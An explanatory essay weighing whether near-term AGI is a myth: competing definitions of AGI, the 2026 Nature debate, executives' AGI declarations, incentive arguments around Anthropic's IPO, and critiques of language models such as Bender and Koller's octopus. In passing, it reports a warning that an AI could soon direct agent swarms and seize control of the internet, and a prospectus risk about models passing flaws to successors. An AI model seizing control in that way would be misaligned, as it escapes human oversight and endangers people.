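# Is near-term artificial general intelligence a myth? The sceptics' case and the replies from world models and reinforcement learning

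## What is being claimed about near-term AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that would match people across the full range of cognitive tasks, unlike a chess program or a tool that reads X-rays. Most of the current debate about when AGI will arrive concerns large language models, the neural networks inside products such as ChatGPT and Claude. Companies train these networks first to predict text and then to carry out tasks. Many critics call the prospect of AGI within a few years a myth, while several executives and some academics hold that AGI is already here. Both groups are looking at the same models, and much of their disagreement comes from how they define AGI.

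### What the term means

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gives a widely cited formal definition of intelligence. It reduces a large collection of informal definitions to one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." To make this exact, the paper has an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. In the paper's toy example, a player guesses how many heads will show when two coins land and wins a dollar for a correct guess. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one head. If the coins are biased, a good agent notices after some rounds and changes its guess.

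The universal intelligence measure defines the intelligence of an agent π as the sum of w(μ) × V(π, μ) over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in μ, and the weight w(μ) is larger for simpler environments. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the emphasis on many environments but rejects basing the weights on Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) notes that the measure is purely theoretical and can't be applied directly to a real system. The formula also ranks agents without specifying how high a machine must score to count as general.

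OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, took the labour market as its yardstick. Its charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Business Standard, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, splits this into two requirements: the system must be capable across many kinds of work, and it must do that work without a person directing each step. Read literally, the definition also covers a great deal of work in kitchens, hospital wards and building sites, which a system could fail at however well it reasons. (OpenAI's contract with Microsoft once gave the term a legal function too, reportedly with a threshold of 100 billion dollars in profit.)

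*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a human standard, defining AGI as an AI that can match or exceed "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well ...". It gives up to 10 points for each of ten abilities: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, memory retrieval, vision, hearing and speed. The list comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition that psychologists derived from a century of test results. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 out of 100 and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57. GPT-5 received full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new information. Only a score of 100 counts as AGI, so a system with full marks for everything except storage would score 90 and not qualify. Hendrycks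 and colleagues deliberately leave out physical skills, and they warn that the score does not directly predict automation.

People can agree on what GPT-4 could do and still disagree about whether it was AGI, because they define AGI differently. Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford announced in 2023 that AGI had arrived, arguing that the language models of the day could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas treats generality and level as separate dimensions: a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first language models were general but barely articulate. GPT-4 passes by that criterion, but it falls 73 points short on the ten-ability score, and it plainly did not outperform people at most paid work.

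### Four claims behind the word "myth"

People who call near-term AGI a myth may mean that the term has no clear meaning, that AGI is impossible, that language models will not lead to it, or that it will not come within a few years. These claims need different evidence, and people can easily shift from one to another.

Even Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term" days before his company launched the model that its president linked to the AGI era, according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) gives a more principled, philosophical version of this complaint. It argues that general intelligence is not a unified capacity, and that AI systems are likely to be superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others, in patterns no human shows. If that is right, there is no single answer to when AI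 will reach human level, though we can still ask when it will be able to do a specific task, such as running a clinical trial unaided.

Showing that AGI is impossible would require a reason that applies to every machine anyone could build, and prominent critics of today's systems do not offer one. Ben Goertzel, who helped found the field called AGI, told Musser that Astra lacks a creative spark, yet he expects machines to surpass people eventually and calls the human level "an arbitrary point". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and perhaps the most persistent critic of language models, recommends hybrid systems made of specialised parts. He would have little reason to give advice on how to build AI if he thought the project was hopeless.

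Marcus criticises both language models and predictions that AGI is near. In a keynote reported by R&D World, he called language models "deeply flawed imitators" and said that society had placed a trillion-dollar bet on the premise that AGI is close. Joscha Bach, another AGI pioneer, argues instead that a truly intelligent system should not have to read the entire internet, and should learn much better than people do from much less reading.

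Someone can doubt that AGI will arrive soon without sharing the sceptics' other doubts. They might accept the ten-ability score as a fair definition, believe that a machine can reach 100, and think language models are the right starting point, yet still expect the missing memory to take another fifteen years of research. A researcher might also think language models are a dead end and expect AGI soon from some other design, so even a good argument against language models does not by itself show when AGI will arrive. Only the claim that AGI is impossible settles the other questions, because if no machine can be AGI, then language models cannot lead to it and it will not arrive by 2030.

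### How a language model is made

A language model starts as a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, set at random. Engineers gather a large body of text and split it into tokens, which are words or parts of words. They feed the network a stretch of text, and it computes a probability for every possible next token. After "the kettle has just", the token "boiled" might get a probability of 0.5. The training program then computes a penalty, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is about 0.7 for a probability of 0.5 and about 3.0 for a probability of 0.05. The program nudges every parameter in the direction that would have made the penalty smaller, then moves on to the next stretch of text.

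This stage, called pretraining, uses trillions of tokens and produces a base model that can plausibly continue almost any text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Developers usually then train the model on example conversations and on people's ratings of its answers, which turns it into something like an assistant.

Reinforcement learning then trains the model on its own attempts. For each problem the model writes many solutions, usually with a chain of thought, which is the intermediate text before the final answer. Each attempt gets a score, and the training program makes the tokens of high-scoring attempts more probable and those of low-scoring attempts less probable. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, an ordinary computer program assigns the score, for instance by running tests on code or comparing an answer with a known result. Greg Brockman,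 OpenAI's president, told an interviewer that better pretraining speeds up reinforcement learning because the model "needs to make fewer mistakes".

A model's parameters normally stay fixed from its release until the next version. Users interact with it through a harness, the software that manages its memory, gives it tools such as a web browser, and calls it repeatedly during long tasks. The harness can greatly affect performance. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's September 2026 model, scored 62.7 or 99.9 per cent on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3, depending on whether the harness preserved its reasoning between moves.

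Critics say that these systems only imitate text, which fairly describes what pretraining rewards. It less clearly describes a system that has been further trained by reinforcement learning, with a program checking its answers. The disagreement over reinforcement learning is largely about how much difference this further training makes.

### Two senses of "world model"

The term "world model" causes nearly as much misunderstanding as "AGI". Suppose someone gives a language model the moves of a chess game as text. As the model processes the moves, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations. A researcher can train a small classifier, called a probe, to identify from those numbers which piece is on which square. If the probe succeeds on games it has not seen before, the language model has a world model in the weak sense, meaning that the state of the board can be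 read from its activations.

In the strong sense, a world model is a simulator. It takes a state and a possible action, computes the resulting state, and lets the system compare several courses of action before taking one. A traditional chess engine does this when it looks ahead through thousands of continuations. The computer scientist Stuart Russell remarked in IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI* that "AI has been using world models since the 1950s".

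A language model can represent the board without using a simulator to plan. Finding the board in its activations therefore does not refute a critic who denies that language models plan this way, and catching it planning badly does not show that it lacks the representation. If a researcher alters the activations to encode a different board and the model's next move changes to match, the model does use the representation, though perhaps only to choose that move.

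### The exchange in Nature

On 2 February 2026, *Nature* published a comment by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, four academics at the University of California San Diego. Vannacci, in *Intelligenza umana e LLM*, gives the comment's title as "Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear".

Their argument starts from people everyone already considers generally intelligent. In the university's account of the comment, Johnson explains that they look for breadth, or ability in several domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, or strong performance in each. They do not require perfection, mastery of every task or superhuman ability, because no individual human meets those standards. General intelligence also need not work the way a human brain does. It does not require a mobile body either, since Stephen Hawking's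 physical limits did not make him less intelligent.

Chen and colleagues sort the evidence for general intelligence into three levels. The first is conversation good enough to pass a Turing test, in which judges exchange text with a person and a machine and try to tell them apart. In one such study, judges took the model GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time. The second level is expert performance, such as winning gold medals at academic olympiads and solving doctoral-level problems in several fields. The third is making revolutionary discoveries, which few humans ever do. Chen and colleagues hold that the best language models have reached the first two levels, and conclude that if individual humans have general intelligence, so do these models.

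Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the long version of their reply in Nature, first object that this changes the definition of AGI, which used to mean flexible competence that survives novelty. They argue that success on well-known tests is poor evidence of such competence, because developers increasingly train on the tests themselves or on very similar material. They add that quite different processes can produce the same output. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to sort photographs by whether they had people in them, and could do so even with new pictures, but few would credit a pigeon with flexible reasoning for this. In a more recent comparison, language models often agreed with human raters on how reliable a news source was. When the evidence was thin or conflicting, however, the people tended to lower their confidence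 or withhold judgement, while the models still gave confident verdicts.

The news comparison is the most useful part of the reply because it identifies a difference in behaviour that a tally of final answers would miss. The economic evidence is weaker. The reply cites an estimate that AI will raise total factor productivity by at most 0.66 per cent over ten years, but that is a forecast, and Chen and colleagues explicitly deny that profitability is part of intelligence. The reply also appeals to Legg and Hutter as the original standard, which supports only part of its case. Their definition is behavioural. It measures reward across environments and leaves the agent's inner workings open, so it supports the demand that a system perform well in novel situations, but not the complaint that language models produce their answers by the wrong process.

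Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, takes that complaint further, arguing that it is circular to treat a language model's text as evidence of thought when engineers optimise the model to produce text that looks like the work of a thinking person. This seems a serious objection to the Turing-test rung, but it has much less force against the expert rung. Salvaggio himself grants that code either runs or does not, so a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to tell from one that can.

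### The declarations of autumn 2026

In spring 2026 Brockman said he was "70 to 80% there" on AGI. At about the same time, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told a podcaster that AGI already existed. He meant an AI agent that could create a briefly viral app worth a billion dollars, but he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero.

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and Brockman ended the press briefing with the line quoted in Fried's (2026) headline, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. This was not quite a formal claim. When asked whether the company was declaring AGI, Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and was more of a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report quoted in Siegler's (2026) *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. Siegler himself says it has become a marketing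 term. Huang made the claim more bluntly, as Revell (2026) reports in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*.

Marcus replied that Huang "gave no evidence and no definitions", as quoted in Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. He cited a test that he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had proposed, in which a system should complete at least eight of ten very different tasks, and said that Astra managed one or two. The AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject, reviewed the public evidence a week after the launch. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) confirms that neither executive named a definition, a test or a threshold, and adds that no generally accepted test exists.

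By 4 December, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was describing GPT-6.2 Astra in thezvi's *AI #197* as the latest frontier model, smarter than its predecessors but in many ways less useful. Unlike the executives, Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, began with a definition. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, he asks whether Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that a person can do with a computer, and answers "almost". The model turned a small keyboard into a games console from a single prompt, without public instructions. It also wrote an economics paper that he rates above what he would expect from second-year doctoral students, but the paper ran to 182 pages because the model answered every criticism with a new analysis and never cut anything.

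Elon Musk made the boldest declaration so far on 22 November, when he said that superintelligence had undeniably arrived. He was responding to an announcement two days earlier by Levent Alpöge, a researcher at Anthropic, that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had stood since the nineteenth century. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* reports that Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and a critic of language models, answered that no car yet drives itself in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours.

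If the proof stands, it bears on the highest level of Chen and colleagues' scale, which they did not claim the models of early 2026 had reached. It is unclear how much credit the machine deserves, because human researchers still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026). LeCun's example instead tests how quickly a system learns to act in the physical world. Hendrycks and colleagues exclude motor skills from their definition, and Mollick excludes physical work from his, so a machine could meet either definition and still be unable to drive.

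## The case that commercial incentives drive AGI timelines

Executives who announce that AGI is near usually run companies whose value rises when people believe them. Many critics think this explains the announcements better than any research result does. They say AI companies need the money that a promise of AGI brings in, and choose dates that help them raise it.

In *The Myth of AGI*, the sociologist Hanna and the linguist Bender (2025) call AGI a "vague signifier" for a technology that will somehow bring endless abundance. They argue that people define the term to suit their economic arrangements, and that this helps executives avoid accountability while they collect billions in private investment and public money. The AI Now Institute, a policy research group, similarly argues that the companies training very large models constantly say AGI is close and have made this claim central to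 their pitch to investors.

In *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time*, Heaven (2025), senior editor for AI at MIT Technology Review, calls a machine that can do everything "a dream, unmoored from reality" and sees parallels between belief in AGI and conspiracy thinking. The philosopher Shannon Vallor tells him, in a passage reproduced in leaf.dance's *Are you feeling it?*, that people are used to hearing that some technology is the future, but that AGI, unlike computers and the internet, does not exist. This cannot show that AGI is a fantasy, since computers did not exist either until someone built one, but it does mean that investors cannot inspect what they are paying for.

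### The proposed mechanism

*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) gives the most detailed account of how the promise of AGI raises money. It starts from the vagueness of the goal. Technologies with broad or unclear uses attract more varied expectations than narrowly defined ones, and recover more easily from disappointment. A company that promises a new kind of insulin fails if it doesn't produce it, but one that promises general intelligence can talk about curing cancer to one investor and automating offices to another. If a product disappoints, the company can say the real goal still lies ahead.

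A near date gives investors a reason to act now. Belsunces Gonçalves describes how hype makes people fear missing out by creating the impression that an opportunity is about to close. The AI Now Institute cites industry claims that AGI was as little as two years away. But a vague goal is harder to maintain with a near date, because everyone can see when the date has passed. Belsunces Gonçalves uses the term "deep hype" for promises that extend so far into an undefined future that nobody can check them in the present. "AGI by 2027" does not fit that description unless the speaker can also change what counts as AGI.

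The promise and the date then attract capital, at first mostly from venture capital funds, which buy stakes in young companies that may not make a profit for years. These investors can profit from a long shot, so a small change in their beliefs can greatly change how much they think a company is worth. As an invented example, suppose an investor thinks a company has a 2 per cent chance of building AGI and being worth 50 trillion dollars, and will otherwise be worth nothing. On average, the company is worth 1 trillion dollars. If its chief executive persuades the investor that the chance is 3 per cent, that figure rises to 1.5 trillion, although the investor still thinks the company will almost certainly fail. This is why an executive might care so much about sounding confident.

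Companies spend much of the money on chips and data centres, often under contracts that run for years. The AI Now Institute argues that saying AGI is approaching sustains investment in this infrastructure, because the industry has bet that more data and computing power will produce better models. An executive who has signed a multi-year contract cannot easily tell investors that AGI is thirty years off.

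Promises of AGI can also win companies help from governments. Hanna and Bender say that such promises helped to motivate Stargate, an American AI infrastructure project that Donald Trump presented in January 2025 alongside Altman and the investor Masayoshi Son. They say the same of a ten-year ban on state AI laws in a bill that the House of Representatives passed that year. The AI Now Institute adds that the supposed race to AGI gives governments an excuse for doing little about existing systems. It cites Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who dismissed data centres' harm to the climate by arguing that AGI has the best chance of solving climate change.

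In the 1980s the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on a similar promise, the Strategic Computing Initiative, because it hoped for general advances in AI and worried about competition from Japan. According to the AI Now Institute, everyone now regards the programme as a failure, even by its own goals. The failure shows that a government can pay for general AI and not get it, but it is weaker evidence that today's systems will disappoint, since they already earn billions from paying customers.

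People with short timelines do not always support policies that benefit them, either. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, described himself in Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* as "one of the most bullish" about fast progress. Yet he wrote in the New York Times against a proposed ten-year ban on state regulation, which would have spared his company a good deal of trouble. He has also called for limits on chip exports to China, which would hold back Chinese competitors, so both sides can cite his record.

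### A definition in dollars

Critics often cite a leaked agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft. Hanna and Bender report that it defined AGI as a system that could generate $100 billion in profit, a much more precise test than the one in OpenAI's charter.

Profit is an odd measure of intelligence, since a company could make 100 billion dollars from a narrow system with enough users, or build a fully general one and lose money in a price war. The clause supports Hanna and Bender's point that definitions of AGI follow economic arrangements. It fits less well with the idea that companies want to announce AGI early, because such a company would probably not choose so high a threshold. Perhaps the simplest reading is that both companies knew the charter's wording was too loose to use once money depended on it, so they replaced it with a profit figure.

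Brockman said at the Astra launch that the term "AGI" no longer triggered anything in a contract, so the clause in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft seems to have lost its force. If so, OpenAI was not talking of an "AGI era" to change its terms with Microsoft, and it now has one less reason to be careful with the term.

Like Altman, Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, admits that the term is vague. He has said that he has no "one-sentence, pithy definition" of AGI. The AI Now Institute, drawing on a report by the journalist Brian Merchant, says that AGI became central to the companies' marketing. If an executive cannot define AGI, a prediction that it will arrive in three years is hard to prove wrong, so we should give it little weight.

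### What Anthropic told investors

A prospectus, the document a company must publish before selling shares to the public, is a useful check on what executives say elsewhere, because a company that misleads investors in it can face lawsuits. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had submitted a confidential draft to the American securities regulator, and it published the filing on 26 October.

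The draft used the term "Powerful AI". According to The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?*, Anthropic defined this as AI that can surpass top human experts in nearly all cognitive domains, control laboratory equipment and robots, and work for weeks with little or no human help. This is more demanding than most definitions of AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, require only the abilities of a well-educated adult.

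In public, Amodei describes much the same thing, but he also gives numbers. In CBS News' *Why Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei spends so much time warning*, he said he expects AI to become smarter than "most or all humans in most or all ways", and stood by his earlier statement that it could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* reports that he put the chance of catastrophic outcomes at 25 per cent. In September 2026, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, he warned that an AI able to direct a swarm of agents and seize control of the whole internet might be six to twelve months away.

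Anthropic is more guarded with investors. It writes that advanced AI "could" pose existential risks if people do not develop and deploy it responsibly, and that it cannot assure investors that it will achieve its purpose of benefiting humanity. Zvi Mowshowitz, reviewing the public filing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. He thinks it plays down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety.

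He finds Anthropic much more definite about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. On his reading, this is the core of the business plan, and Anthropic says it will lose to its rivals without it. The company also lists self-improvement as a risk, telling investors that models could pass flaws on to their successors, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. So the incentive argument is right that Anthropic sells shares partly on the prospect of extraordinary capabilities. The filing gives less support to the idea that executives promise far more in interviews than under legal scrutiny, because its description of what AI will be able to do is about as ambitious as Amodei's.

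Anthropic's 93 pages of risks, out of 335, attracted a lot of attention. SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI, listed its risks in 38 pages when it went public in June. But Jay Ritter, who studies public offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies commonly list many risks, and a warning can protect a company if something goes wrong later. The length of the list is therefore poor evidence of how worried Anthropic's leaders are.

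### The sale and the bills

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. The company and its founders sold about 980 million shares at 83 dollars each, above the original range of 70 to 78 dollars, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). The offering and a private sale of shares to other technology companies raised more than 107 billion dollars in total. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) calls the offering the largest in history and says the price valued Anthropic at about 1.5 trillion dollars. The shares rose 17 per cent on the first day. The seven founders together own about 10 per cent of the company, worth nearly 150 billion dollars at the offer price, so few people have a larger financial interest in optimism about AI.

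Anthropic has also signed non-cancellable deals for chips and data centres that commit it to paying roughly 500 billion dollars, including 110 billion to Amazon and 114.5 billion to Google, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). Some run for ten years, and Anthropic must pay whether or not it uses what it has bought. Mowshowitz, in thezvi, puts the total at about 800 billion.

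Anthropic needs customers to pay these bills but may not need AGI, even though its position looks like the trap that critics describe, in which a company has spent so much that it must keep the promise of AGI alive. It took in 16.3 billion dollars in the first half of 2026, up from 1.2 billion a year earlier, and 16.8 billion in the third quarter alone. At that rate, its revenue would be about 67 billion dollars a year. Spread evenly over ten years, commitments of 500 billion dollars would require 50 billion a year, and commitments of 800 billion would require 80 billion. Current sales would therefore cover the lower bill, with little left for salaries and other expenses, but would have to grow to cover the higher one. Sales of ordinary business software could supply that growth.

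Anthropic's sales might stall. Its five biggest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of the year, and many customers can stop buying whenever they like. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, says AI has brought no financial payoff to American companies outside the technology industry. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* concludes that Anthropic has to turn the hype around its product into paying customers. If sales stalled, its executives would have a much stronger reason to point to AGI.

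Anthropic's share price is weak evidence of what investors believe about AGI. Google and Microsoft bought shares in the private sale, but both sell Anthropic computing power, so they gain from its spending as well as its success. Index funds, which buy whatever is in a stock-market index, may take up to 30 per cent of the offered shares by the end of the year without anyone at those funds forming a view about AGI. SpaceX's offering in June more clearly raised money on the promise of AGI. Maréchal (2026) writes in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know* that a major part of SpaceX's pitch depended on the claim that the industry is about to create AGI or superintelligence.

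### How far a motive discounts a claim

A claim can be true even if the person making it profits from it. Drug companies profit from saying that their drugs work, and many do work. We give the company's word little weight and ask for a trial.

We should give a prediction less weight if the speaker would probably have made it even if it were false. Suppose you think there is a 20 per cent chance of AGI within five years, and then hear a chief executive predict it. He stands to gain from the prediction, so you think there is a 90 per cent chance he would make it if AGI is coming in that time and an 80 per cent chance if it is not. By Bayes' rule, your estimate should rise only to about 22 per cent. Now suppose you hear the same prediction from someone with no stake, who you think would be 90 per cent likely to make it if AGI is coming but only 20 per cent likely if it is not. Your estimate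 should then rise from 20 to about 53 per cent.

The discount can therefore be severe, but it has a limit. If the executive would have made the prediction regardless, it gives you no reason to move from 20 per cent in either direction. Hanna and Bender say that AGI "certainly does not refer to any particular imminent technology", but an argument about incentives cannot establish that. They also need an argument about what language models can do, and they begin one when they describe ChatGPT as a program proficient at one thing, predicting words from other words.

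The discount also does not apply to evidence that other people can check. If an independent organisation runs a test, or mathematicians verify a proof, it hardly matters what the company stood to gain. The AI Now Institute objects that companies base their claims on tests of closed questions with clear answers, and that these tests are poor proxies for curing cancer. That is a good reason to look carefully at what each test measures, but it applies whether or not the companies stand to profit.

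Most people who have seen unreleased models own shares in the companies that build them, so anyone who ignores claims from people with a financial stake also ignores most of the inside information.

### Scott Alexander's reply

In October 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander, writing in Astral Codex Ten, rejected as "clearly false" the claims that AI companies warn of human extinction to boost their share prices, distract from present harms or shut out competitors.

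He begins with experts who do not work for AI companies. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences, most of them academics, over half saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared a Turing Award for their work on deep learning, both turned to public warnings in 2023. (Alexander counts both as unaffiliated, although Hinton worked at Google until he resigned that year.)

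Company leaders also expressed these worries before they had companies to promote. Amodei took part in a long debate about the danger of superintelligence in 2013, when he did not work in technology. In February 2015, ten months before he started OpenAI, Altman said superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence and asked governments to regulate it. Some employees have since risked or given up money to speak out. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and risked losing 2 million dollars in equity by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, probably giving up millions.

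Alexander's evidence seems to answer the charge that company leaders invented the danger to sell shares. It is weaker against the claim that they choose convenient dates for AGI, because almost all of it concerns danger. A researcher can think that AI has a 10 per cent chance of destroying humanity and still not expect AGI before 2070. Researchers were also much more doubtful about the industry's methods than about the danger. The AI Now Institute cites a 2025 survey of nearly 500 AI researchers in which 76 per cent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

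Coxon's resignation is relevant to AGI timelines. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* reports that he wrote that AI developers "earnestly believe" their technology could wipe out humanity before the decade is over. He had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic and had a strong financial reason to keep quiet, so this is good evidence that at least some insiders sincerely expect extremely powerful AI within a few years. It is weaker evidence that they are right, because colleagues who read the same results and talk mostly to each other can share a mistake. Philip Ball, who wrote the Prospect article, suspects that the industry has come to believe its own myth.

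Alexander's history also suggests that the belief may have led to the financial stake, because people who already thought AGI was possible and important were more likely to found companies to build it. If so, the founders' optimism needs no commercial explanation. But founders would also be an unrepresentative sample of informed opinion, so we should not treat their agreement as a consensus. Money could still have pulled their dates closer once the companies existed. The passage Alexander quotes from Altman's 2015 warning can't show whether this happened, because it gives no date to compare with later ones.

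Motives could also differ a good deal within one company. In 2017 Amodei, then at OpenAI, hired Page Hedley to advise on policy, and Hedley proposed that AI companies form a coalition to avoid a dangerous race. Hedley later told the New Yorker that Brockman kept returning to how to raise more money and how to win. Alexander tells this story to show that Amodei was sincere, but it also shows that OpenAI's leaders were under commercial pressure, as the critics say.

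### Whether warnings sell too

Critics reply that fear of AI is also good advertising. The Contrarian's *The Other AIs* argues that talk of AI's unprecedented power inspires awe that attracts funding, and that a slowdown could give some companies more time to raise profits before they sell shares. O'Sullivan's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (2025) objects to the story that superintelligence is inevitable and only its makers can keep everyone safe. In CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* (2025), Amodei answered a version of this complaint by saying that people can already verify some of his concerns, while others depend on the future, and that "we're not always gonna be right".

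The rejoinder risks being unfalsifiable, because if both optimism and fear count as sales pitches, executives could prove their good faith only by saying nothing. But we can look at where the warnings appear. A company that used extinction to attract investors would presumably describe it most vividly in the document it wrote for them, and Mowshowitz found that Anthropic used milder language there. Lawyers may be partly responsible for the cautious wording. Still, when Reuters described the draft in September, the venture capitalist Byron Deeter, whose firm has invested in Anthropic, played down the warnings on television, while also praising the company for its disclosures. An investor would have little reason to play down warnings that were helping to sell the shares.

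Warnings might still be useful with regulators or business customers. They also have drawbacks, since politicians in both major American parties have begun trying to slow AI down, and Anthropic tells investors that public backlash and sweeping regulation could damage its business.

The companies' calls for a slower pace are harder to interpret. In September 2026 Amodei called for a slowdown to focus on safety, and the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI joined him. Ten days later Anthropic released what it described as its best model yet. Anthropic told investors in its draft prospectus that staying at the frontier inherently requires a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases, according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (2026). Mowshowitz concludes from the public filing that Anthropic will bring in outside evaluators on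 its own, but will slow down only if the whole industry does.

We can infer little about motive from this apparent hypocrisy. A company that sincerely wanted everyone to slow down, but feared losing its customers if it stopped alone, would call for a collective slowdown and keep releasing models in the meantime. So would a company that wanted a reputation for caution without giving anything up. To tell the two apart, we would have to look at sacrifices that Anthropic makes and its rivals do not. One possible measure is the share of its AI research computing power that goes to safety work, which was about 6 per cent in a sample week in July, according to Reuters. That is a real expense, though a modest one for a company whose chief executive has put the chance of catastrophe at 25 per cent.

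Some sceptics also have a financial interest. Alexander points out that LeCun runs an AI company worth 3 billion dollars, and Hanna and Bender end their essay by recommending, among other things, their own book, *The AI Con*. A book is a very small interest compared with the Anthropic founders' 150 billion dollars, so it gives readers less reason to discount what Hanna and Bender say. LeCun's interest is larger than theirs, but his case against language models rests on claims about how they work. His company's value doesn't refute those claims, just as Amodei's shares don't refute Amodei's.

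## The case that language models are the wrong kind of system

Bender, LeCun and Marcus all argue that the way language models work will keep them from general intelligence, but they disagree about what the models lack. Bender says it is contact with the things words refer to, LeCun says training on sensory data, and Marcus says explicit rules. Other critics claim to have mathematical reasons why no machine will reach general intelligence. These arguments don't all support each other. If Marcus is right, engineers could fix a language model by adding parts to it, whereas a valid proof that no machine can be generally intelligent would also rule out the machines LeCun wants to build.

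### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only on linguistic form cannot learn meaning. They define form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file, and meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker uses it to communicate. Someone who says "open the window" has a particular window in mind, and understanding the words means working out that intention. Text contains only the words, so a system that learns from nothing else cannot learn how they relate to what speakers intend.

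Bender and Koller illustrate this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is good at statistics, and in time it can predict how B will reply to A. It then cuts the cable and answers in B's place. Small talk goes well, because a coherent reply is enough. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus can only repeat something B used to say on similar occasions, such as "Cool idea, great job!" Finally, a bear chases A, who has a couple of sticks and asks for help making a weapon. Bender and Koller say the octopus must fail here, because it does not know what a bear or a stick is.

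When Bender and Koller gave the plea about the bear to GPT-2, an OpenAI model of the time, it produced "You're not going to get away with this!" Today's chatbots give sensible advice about bears, so the story has proved a poor forecast of behaviour. But Bender and Koller excluded systems whose training data add something to form, such as reading tests with marked answers. They also granted that a learner able to recognise unit tests, which pair a program's inputs with its correct outputs, might learn what code means. Cheng and Cotterell (2026) note in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora* that later training on people's ratings also goes beyond text, so in its strict form the argument applies only to base models.

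Even for base models, the premise that text holds only one side of the relation seems too strong. The world constrains what people write about it. Timetables reflect the distances between cities, and most stories about dropped glasses end with broken ones. The most efficient way to predict such text may be to represent those distances and how glasses break. Similarly, a network called Othello-GPT seems to have represented a game board after training on lists of moves. *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus* (Guerzhoy, 2024) uses the history of physics to argue against the octopus argument. Physicists inferred atoms from indirect evidence long before anyone could make an image of one.

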